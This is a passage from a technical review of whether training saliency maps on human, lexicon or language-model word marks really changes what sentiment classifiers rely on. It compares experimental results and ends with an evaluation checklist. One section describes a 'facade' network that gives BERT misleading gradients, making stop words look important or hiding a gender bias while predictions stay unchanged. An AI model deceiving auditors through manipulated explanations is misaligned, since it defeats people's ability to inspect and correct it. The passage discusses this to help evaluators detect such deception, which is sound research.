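| "crowded" only | 0.30 | +0.70 | −0.30 |

A list that contains both words strengthens "crowded", the distraction, as much as "quick", the real opinion word. A list that contains only "crowded" is worse, because it reverses the correction. A list could easily omit "quick", because the word is positive when it describes service but negative when it describes how soon a battery dies. The classification loss may stop the classifier from labelling the service negative, but IEGA ignores the sign of a word's influence. The classifier could therefore satisfy both losses by treating "crowded" as a sign of good service.

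The list also marks the same words when the aspect is the place, so the correction contains no information about how the two cases differ. Standard test data would hardly reveal the damage, because most test items come from sentences whose aspects all share one sentiment.

### Letting the classifier adjust the marks

Choi and colleagues argue that it can be better to ask people for less work and rely more on the classifier. Annotators could judge each word in the vocabulary once instead of every time it occurs. For SST, that would take about 16,000 decisions instead of 208,000, or none if a lexicon already exists.

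The SANA method first trains the attention of a small recurrent network on the lexicon marks. For each marked word, it sets the word's attention weight to zero, rescales the other weights and recomputes the prediction. If the probabilities change by less than 0.3, SANA halves the strength of the mark. It then retrains the network with the adjusted marks and repeats the process up to five times.

| Training | SST accuracy (%) | IMDB accuracy (%) |
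|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, no marks | 83.96 | 88.07 |
| Recurrent network, lexicon marks | 85.12 | 89.30 |
| Recurrent network, lexicon marks with SANA | 85.72 | 90.10 |
| BERT, no marks | 91.67 | 94.10 |

The unadjusted lexicon provided more than half of the improvement. BERT without any marks still performed far better, and Choi and colleagues did not test whether SANA would also improve BERT.

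They also had people mark 500 IMDB reviews, and training on those reviews gave higher accuracy with the human marks than with the lexicon. SANA was more accurate once it had 1,000 or more labelled reviews, but there were no human marks beyond the original 500. The experiment supports using a lexicon when human marks are scarce, but it doesn't show that a lexicon's marks are better than human marks on the same reviews.

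SANA would not reliably solve the problem with aspects. If the classifier already ignores "crowded" when it judges the service, removing the attention on that word doesn't change the prediction, and SANA weakens the bad mark. But if the classifier relies on "crowded", the prediction changes and SANA keeps the bad mark, even though this is the case that needs correcting.

Rehman and colleagues also use the classifier to make new targets, but they first train attention on human marks for three epochs. They then switch to the five words that the classifier's outputs rank as most important. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, human marks raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.4 points, depending on the language, and the complete procedure added another 1.4 to 1.7 points. Accuracy fell when they left out either stage.

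Their formula for importance is odd, though. It compares the classifier's output for the full text with its output for one, two or three neighbouring words, and gives a higher score the more the two differ. If the classifier receives only those words, "superb" would score low because it leads to the same prediction as the full review. The formula makes more sense if the program removes the words from the text instead.

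A model may be able to produce plausible word scores without any human marks. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) used only class labels to train a single model that classifies a text and scores its words. They report that its scores agree better with human annotations than those of earlier methods. Such a model may suit a developer who mainly wants a readable saliency map, but it has no human marks to steer it away from a shortcut that predicts the labels.

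### Marks from a language model

Unlike a word list, a large language model can take the aspect into account. A developer can give it the sentence about the crowded place and ask which words express the opinion of the service.

Mihaila used a language model to mark 5,971 training sentences from a version of SST. People would have needed about 180 hours to do this, at the 110 seconds per rationale that Joshi and colleagues measured. A person first marked 30 example sentences to show what a useful rationale looks like. Mihaila also tested the procedure against human marks on hate speech, and kept a sentence only if the language model had given it the correct label. That filter removes some bad rationales, but a language model can label a sentence correctly and still mark the wrong words, just as a classifier can label it correctly while relying on the wrong words. Mihaila used the marks to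 train a separate explanation network, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would improve a classifier.

Another approach is to give the classifier the language model's rationales as extra input. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* describes one such system, SHIELD, in which GPT-3.5 extracts rationales from a post. One small model encodes the post and another encodes the rationales. The drawback is that the language model must also process every new post, whereas gradient correction needs marks only during training.

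Rehman and colleagues gave three language models no examples and compared the words they chose with human marks. The last row shows results for a small classifier trained on human marks, with word scores from the procedure described above. All figures are F1 scores.

| Source of the marks | Telugu | Hindi | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
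| Mistral Large | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Small classifier trained on human marks | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

The words the language models marked matched people's choices about as well as the small classifier's did in Hindi and English, but less well in Telugu, where errors in converting the script may have hurt their performance. In one Hindi post, they marked the insult "dogs" but missed the words for "bark" and for feeling offended, which the annotator had also marked. Rehman and colleagues add Llama's words to the final explanation but don't train the classifier on them.

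These language models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, though *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) still finds a gap between models and people on a different task, marking errors in translations. Two rounds of human annotation overlapped with an F1 of 0.45, while four language models scored 0.30 or 0.31 against the human marks. People don't agree very well on this task either, so a low score doesn't mean that most of a model's marks are useless.

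*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about evaluative language, which is closer to sentiment. Agreement was too low for either human or machine annotations to be reliable training data. The annotators, none of them native English speakers, labelled whole sentences. The researchers struggled to judge the labels because they couldn't tell which words each annotator had in mind, so they suggest marking spans of text instead.

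Agreement with people is only an indirect test of whether marks are good for training. A direct test would train the same classifier twice on the same reviews, once with human marks and once with a language model's, and compare accuracy on rewritten reviews and on reviews from new sources. A quicker check is to take fifty sentences that praise one aspect and criticise another, have a person mark them, and count how often the language model picks the opinion word for the wrong aspect.

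## Does a corrected saliency map show what the model really uses?

Even if a person marks exactly the right words, the extra loss applies only to the saliency scores. Training can raise the marked words' scores by making the classifier depend on those words, as intended, or by changing the gradients while the classifier still depends on the same words as before. The saliency map looks equally convincing either way. In the most thorough test on sentiment, the usual training method either changed one kind of map with little effect on the others or barely changed the maps at all, and forcing a deeper change lowered accuracy.

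### Same predictions, different gradients

Two functions with almost the same values can have very different gradients. Adding a fine ripple, 0.01 sin(1000x), to f(x) = x changes the output by at most 0.01, but the gradient, which was 1 everywhere, now varies between −9 and 11. A classifier with ripples like these added would label nearly every text as before, but its gradients would mostly reflect the ripples.

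Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, gave a BERT sentiment classifier misleading gradients. They trained a small second network, called a facade, with the loss −1000A − H, where A is the share of saliency on a chosen set of words and H is the entropy of the facade's label probabilities, which is highest when all labels are equally likely. Training therefore gives the facade large gradients at the chosen words and no preference for any label. When its outputs are added to BERT's, BERT still determines the predictions, but the facade dominates the gradients.

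Apart from its weight, the first term is IEGA's correction loss, computed from the same word scores. Cheng and colleagues chose opinion words, whereas Wang's group chose stop words such as "the" and "of" in one version of the experiment:

| Measure (%) | BERT | BERT with facade |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| Gradient times input: top word is a stop word | 13.9 | 97.2 |
| Gradient times input: stop words' share of saliency | 24.2 | 78.1 |
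| Integrated gradients: top word is a stop word | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Integrated gradients: stop words' share of saliency | 21.4 | 21.8 |

The two classifiers gave the same label to 99% of the sentences, but anyone reading the second one's gradient map would conclude that it relied on stop words to rate films.

Integrated gradients resisted the manipulation because they average the slope over a whole path. In the ripple example, the average slope between 0 and 1 equals the total change in output, which the ripple can alter by at most 0.01. But when Wang and colleagues also trained BERT to have small gradients before adding the facade, a stop word ranked highest in 46.7% of the integrated-gradient maps. LIME doesn't use gradients, so this manipulation doesn't affect it.

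The same trick can conceal a bias. Wang's group trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using data with few female surgeons and few male physicians. Pronouns such as "he" and "her" had 15% more saliency than the average word. With the facade added, they had 56% less, while accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 95.5%.

Cheng and colleagues cite this work as a reason to correct gradients. It is at least as good a reason to distrust corrected gradients, since Wang's group produced the misleading maps by training with a loss on the saliency map. Using the gradient of the loss instead of a logit doesn't prevent this. Adding the same function to every logit no longer changes the map, but the facade experiments produced misleading maps even with the loss gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that loss gradients can differ greatly between networks whose losses are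 nearly the same.

Still, the facade was built deliberately, using a separate network, and the merged classifier was as large as the larger version of BERT. In preliminary experiments, manipulating the gradients of a single network during training noticeably lowered its accuracy, so ordinary gradient correction may not produce anything like a facade. A pure facade would also do badly on a deletion test, because removing stop words would rarely change the label, whereas IEGA's deletion scores went up.

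### Checking with scores that training did not use

Ferreira and colleagues looked for this problem in ordinary explanation regularisation. They trained BigBird on the 6,920 SST training sentences and their rationales, with the absolute-error loss that Joshi and colleagues had favoured. They used 15 random seeds for each version and trained three different scores:

- top-layer attention, which is the attention from the start marker in the last layer
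- attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much of each input word reaches the start marker
- gradient times input

They then checked every classifier with all three scores and with three more that they never trained: ALTI and two versions of DecompX. These methods split the network's internal vectors into contributions from each input word and follow them through the layers. ALTI and DecompX did best when Ferreira and colleagues tested all six scores by removing words from an uncorrected classifier's input, so they probably show more accurately which words that classifier uses.

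The table gives agreement with the human marks on SST validation sentences, measured by AUC. AUC is the percent chance that a randomly chosen marked word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random scores would get 50. "Joint" means the usual sum of two losses, and "constrained" is a stricter version explained below.

| Score trained | Attention | Rollout | Gradient times input | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with output layer |
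|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Attention, joint | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Rollout, joint | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Gradient times input, joint | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |
| Attention, constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
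| Gradient times input, constrained | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 |

Training attention with the joint loss raised its agreement with the marked words from 35.6 to 78.6. ALTI's agreement rose by 5.5 points, and the other four scores moved by less than one. A layer-by-layer check showed that only the top layer had changed, so the rise in attention's score alone does not show that the classifier learned to rely on the marked words.

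Lower layers can copy information about "food" to the position of "superb", so the classifier can satisfy a loss on top-layer attention and still rely on "food". Zhong and colleagues' attention weights on MPQA similarly agreed better with the marks but did not show which words were most influential.

Gradient times input, the saliency score that IEGA trains, hardly improved under the joint loss, rising from 50.7 to 53.8. The explanation loss ended at 0.432, well above the 0.349 the network reached when Ferreira and colleagues trained it on that loss alone. They had chosen the training settings by classification loss, which favours settings that leave the explanation loss high if lowering it makes classification worse. When they gradually increased the weight of the explanation loss, that loss fell but the classification loss rose.

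### Forcing the explanation loss down

To see what happens when the map really does match the marks, Ferreira and colleagues turned the explanation loss into a constraint:

minimise L_c subject to L_E ≤ b,

where L_c is the classification loss, L_E the explanation loss and b a bound close to the lowest value that L_E can reach. In practice, the program minimises L_c + μ(L_E − b) and adjusts μ during training. While L_E is above the bound, μ grows and the marks count for more. Once L_E is below it, μ shrinks again.

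The constraint raised agreement for gradient times input to 81.5. Every untrained score also improved, but ALTI gained 16 points while DecompX gained only 3 to 7. On 50 Yelp reviews that Ferreira and colleagues had marked with help from a language model, gradient times input gained 18 points, one version of DecompX gained less than 3, and the other didn't improve. Constraining rollout had a much broader effect and raised DecompX by 18 to 24 points on SST.

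The classifiers paid for this in macro-F1, shown here with the standard deviation over 15 runs:

| Score trained | SST | Long film reviews | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 ± 0.5 | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 94.4 ± 1.0 | 91.2 ± 1.6 |
| Attention, joint | 94.3 ± 0.7 | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| Rollout, joint | 94.1 ± 0.8 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 94.8 ± 0.7 | 91.9 ± 1.0 |
| Gradient times input, joint | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 91.1 ± 3.4 | 94.7 ± 0.5 | 91.3 ± 1.4 |
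| Attention, constrained | 94.5 ± 0.5 | 90.6 ± 4.8 | 94.5 ± 1.3 | 90.7 ± 2.2 |
| Rollout, constrained | 91.1 ± 0.8 | 89.6 ± 2.7 | 92.4 ± 0.8 | 89.2 ± 0.9 |
| Gradient times input, constrained | 91.6 ± 1.5 | 75.8 ± 15.1 | 89.0 ± 6.2 | 83.4 ± 7.6 |

When gradient times input was constrained, macro-F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.6 on SST and from 91.0 to 75.8 on long film reviews. Even these figures probably overstate performance, because only about one seed in three reached a low value for both losses, and Ferreira and colleagues had to train extra models to get their 15 runs.

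In three runs by Joshi and colleagues, training gradient times input seemed to improve out-of-domain results by 5.7 points on long film reviews and 2.5 on Yelp. In the joint results, which used 15 runs of a very similar set-up, the gains were 0.1 and 0.3 points. The gains from training attention held up better, at 2.1 and 0.7 points. A one-sided Welch's t-test on these averages gives p-values of about 0.06 and 0.01. Much of the gain came from having fewer bad runs, which fits the smaller spread that Joshi and colleagues saw.

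Ferreira and colleagues conclude that relying more on the marked words doesn't seem to cause the gains on new sources. This is convincing for attention, because macro-F1 rose while most of the untrained scores stayed the same. They also find that classifiers that do rely more on the marked words get worse, but this may depend on how strict the constraint was.

A calculation shows how strict the constraint is. The SST rationales cover 46% of the words, and the target for gradient times input is 1 for every marked word. But Ferreira and colleagues scale the scores so that their squares add up to 1, so several words can't all score 1. If the loss uses these scaled scores, the best possible map for a 25-word sentence with 12 marked words gives each marked word the same score, 1/√12 or 0.29. Its loss is 0.34, close to the bound of 0.35. A map with all its saliency on one marked word has a loss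 of 0.44 and breaks the constraint, although it would be perfect under IEGA's loss. The constraint therefore made the classifier spread its saliency almost evenly over nearly half the sentence, including words that may have had little to do with the sentiment. It isn't surprising that this hurt, but it doesn't show that relying on one or two well-chosen opinion words would hurt too.

### Can IEGA's gains be reconciled with this?

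Cheng and colleagues reported better maps and slightly higher accuracy from a joint loss on gradient times input, the combination that did almost nothing for Ferreira and colleagues. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Cheng and colleagues | Ferreira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | sentiment towards one aspect | overall sentiment |
| Marked words | opinion words for the aspect | 46% of the words |
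| Loss on the map | total share of the marked words | distance from a target for every word |
| Weight of that loss | 0.01 | 1 |
| Measure of agreement | rank of the best marked word | ranks of all marked words |
| Scores checked | only the trained one | the trained one and five others |
| Runs | not reported | 15 |

The choice of measure could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose one marked word in the 25-word sentence has the highest score and the other 24 words are in random order. Hit rate and reciprocal rank would both be perfect, but AUC would be only 54, because the top word outranks all 13 unmarked words while the other 11 marked words outrank only half of them on average. Gradient times input had almost the same AUC under the joint loss, at 53.8. The joint loss may have moved one marked word to the top of many maps, which would barely raise AUC.

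The task probably matters too. When the marked words are the opinion words for the aspect, relying on them should help the classifier find the right label, so reducing one loss should also help reduce the other. With SST's long rationales, the two losses can conflict.

The weights make the disagreement harder to explain. In the 25-word example, the absolute errors of the best and worst maps differ by about 0.28. At a weight of 1, that is about 28 times the most that IEGA's loss can contribute, yet IEGA's loss apparently had the larger effect. Cheng and colleagues' plain classifier did much better a year later, which is a reason to suspect that their earlier baseline was weak or that the result came from a lucky single run.

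Cheng and colleagues did not check IEGA with any saliency score they hadn't trained, so we don't know whether LIME or DecompX would also show more weight on "satisfied". The gains on rewritten reviews are the best evidence of a real change in the model, because they don't depend on a saliency map.

### Would random marks do as well?

If attention training helps without making a classifier rely on the marked words, the choice of words may not matter much. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this on sentiment, hate speech and stance detection in *BERT, are you paying attention?* They compared training attention on human-marked words with training it on the same number of random words, avoiding the marked ones where possible. The random words often improved performance about as much as the human-marked ones.

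Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the extra loss acts as noise that makes overfitting harder. To test this, they shuffled the training labels so there was nothing real to learn. Plain BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps, and attention training held this back. That would explain why Ferreira and colleagues got fewer bad runs with a loss that left most other scores unchanged. Herrewijnen and colleagues also computed SHAP values, which did not follow the changes in attention.

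When the data contained a strong shortcut, training on human-marked words did reduce the classifier's dependence on it more than training on random words. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and, in 25%, 50% or 75% of them, changed the sentence endings to exclamation marks if the review was positive and to question marks if it was negative. They then tested the classifiers on reviews with the punctuation reversed. The random words never included the planted punctuation, so both kinds of training drew attention away from it, and the advantage of human marks must come from which words attention moved to.

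### Planted shortcuts in images

The clearest comparison between changing a map and changing a classifier comes from images, where researchers can choose the shortcut. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the garment. They planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images but was random in the main test set. The garment's outline served as the human mark.

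They compared two uses of the outline. One was a loss on the saliency map, in two versions. The first version penalises the share of saliency outside the garment. That share is 1 − A, so apart from a constant this is IEGA's loss, applied to plain gradients instead of gradient times input. The second version compares the whole map with the outline. The other use of the outline leaves the map alone and gives the network an extra copy of each training image with everything but the garment blanked out:

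L = L_c(full image) + λL_c(garment only).

The losses on the map raised the garment's share of saliency by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the garment-only copies raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the weight for each loss by accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts, so all these accuracy gains are somewhat inflated.

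Even small weights shifted the maps, and larger ones added little. This makes it more plausible that IEGA's weight of 0.01 could change a map, but it doesn't show that the classifier changed too. Integrated gradients and other gradient scores improved along with the one being trained, while LIME, SHAP and a score based on covering parts of the image improved less.

Dembinsky and colleagues measured reliance without a saliency map by testing the networks on images that showed only the garment or only the shortcut. Garment-only training was the most reliable way to raise accuracy on the garment images relative to the shortcut images. It worked best for the coloured square and the strongly predictive backgrounds, which blanking removes completely, and less well for the tint, which also colours the garment. Reviews probably have both kinds of shortcut. Keeping only the opinion words would remove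 a "3 / 10" at the end of a review, but not a misleading association of an opinion word itself, such as "cheap".

Ross and colleagues had much more success when they used a loss on gradients to remove the grey patches' influence on digit recognition. Their marks pointed directly at the patch, and their penalty depended on the absolute size of the gradients instead of their shares. Either difference might explain the better result, so the image results don't rule out changing behaviour with a loss on the map. They do show that the map can improve a lot while the classifier improves only a little.

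Deletion tests did not settle whether a corrected map shows what the model uses. Dembinsky and colleagues removed pixels in order of saliency and recorded how soon the prediction changed. When backgrounds were strongly predictive, the garment-only training made the network more accurate and more reliant on the garment, yet the deletion scores of all six saliency methods fell. An uncorrected network that relied on the coloured square could score very well, because its map correctly highlighted the square. A good deletion score therefore supports the map, but the classifier may still be bad.

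Different deletion tests can also give conflicting results. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify brain tumours with a loss that keeps its saliency maps consistent when an image is flipped or cropped. The share of saliency inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. A test that restores the most salient pixels first improved from 0.73 to 0.78, while a test that deletes them first worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third test stayed at 0.57. With standard deviations of about 0.07, these changes could all be noise. The test results don't show that the maps became more faithful, even though the maps matched the tumours better.

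### What a careful evaluation needs

To find out whether gradient correction has changed a classifier, a developer needs evidence that doesn't come from the corrected score. For aspect-based sentiment, that would mean the following:

- Compute several scores that training did not use, and include at least one that doesn't depend on gradients, such as LIME. Wang and colleagues recommend methods that are as varied as possible. If only the trained score and its close relatives improve, the map has probably changed more than the classifier.
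- Delete the marked words themselves and compare the loss of confidence before and after correction. This needs no saliency map. A corrected classifier should lose more when "quick" is missing from a sentence about quick service, and less when "crowded" is missing. Removing words can leave ungrammatical fragments that make a model behave erratically, as Kamp and colleagues point out, so deleting equally many random words is a useful comparison. Srinivas and Fleuret advise measuring the change in probability or accuracy and not in the logits.
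- Run ordinary deletion tests on the maps as well, both removing the top words and keeping only those words, and report the results separately from agreement with the marks. Akter and colleagues argue for this separation because one kind of improvement is so easily mistaken for the other.
- Test on reviews from new sources and on rewritten reviews, above all those that reverse the opinion about the target aspect. A planted shortcut is worth adding, since that is where human marks had a clear advantage over random ones.
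- Train a version with random marks. If it improves as much as the version with human marks, the extra loss is useful but the annotation was unnecessary.
- Use many seeds for every version and report the spread. On long film reviews, the plain classifier's standard deviation in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments was 4.4 points. With that much variation, three runs of each version have a good chance (80%, at the usual 5% threshold) of detecting only a difference of about 10 points, and 15 runs one of about 4.5. Detecting a gain of 2 points would take about 75 runs of each, which is affordable for a model the size of BERT but far more than any of these studies used.
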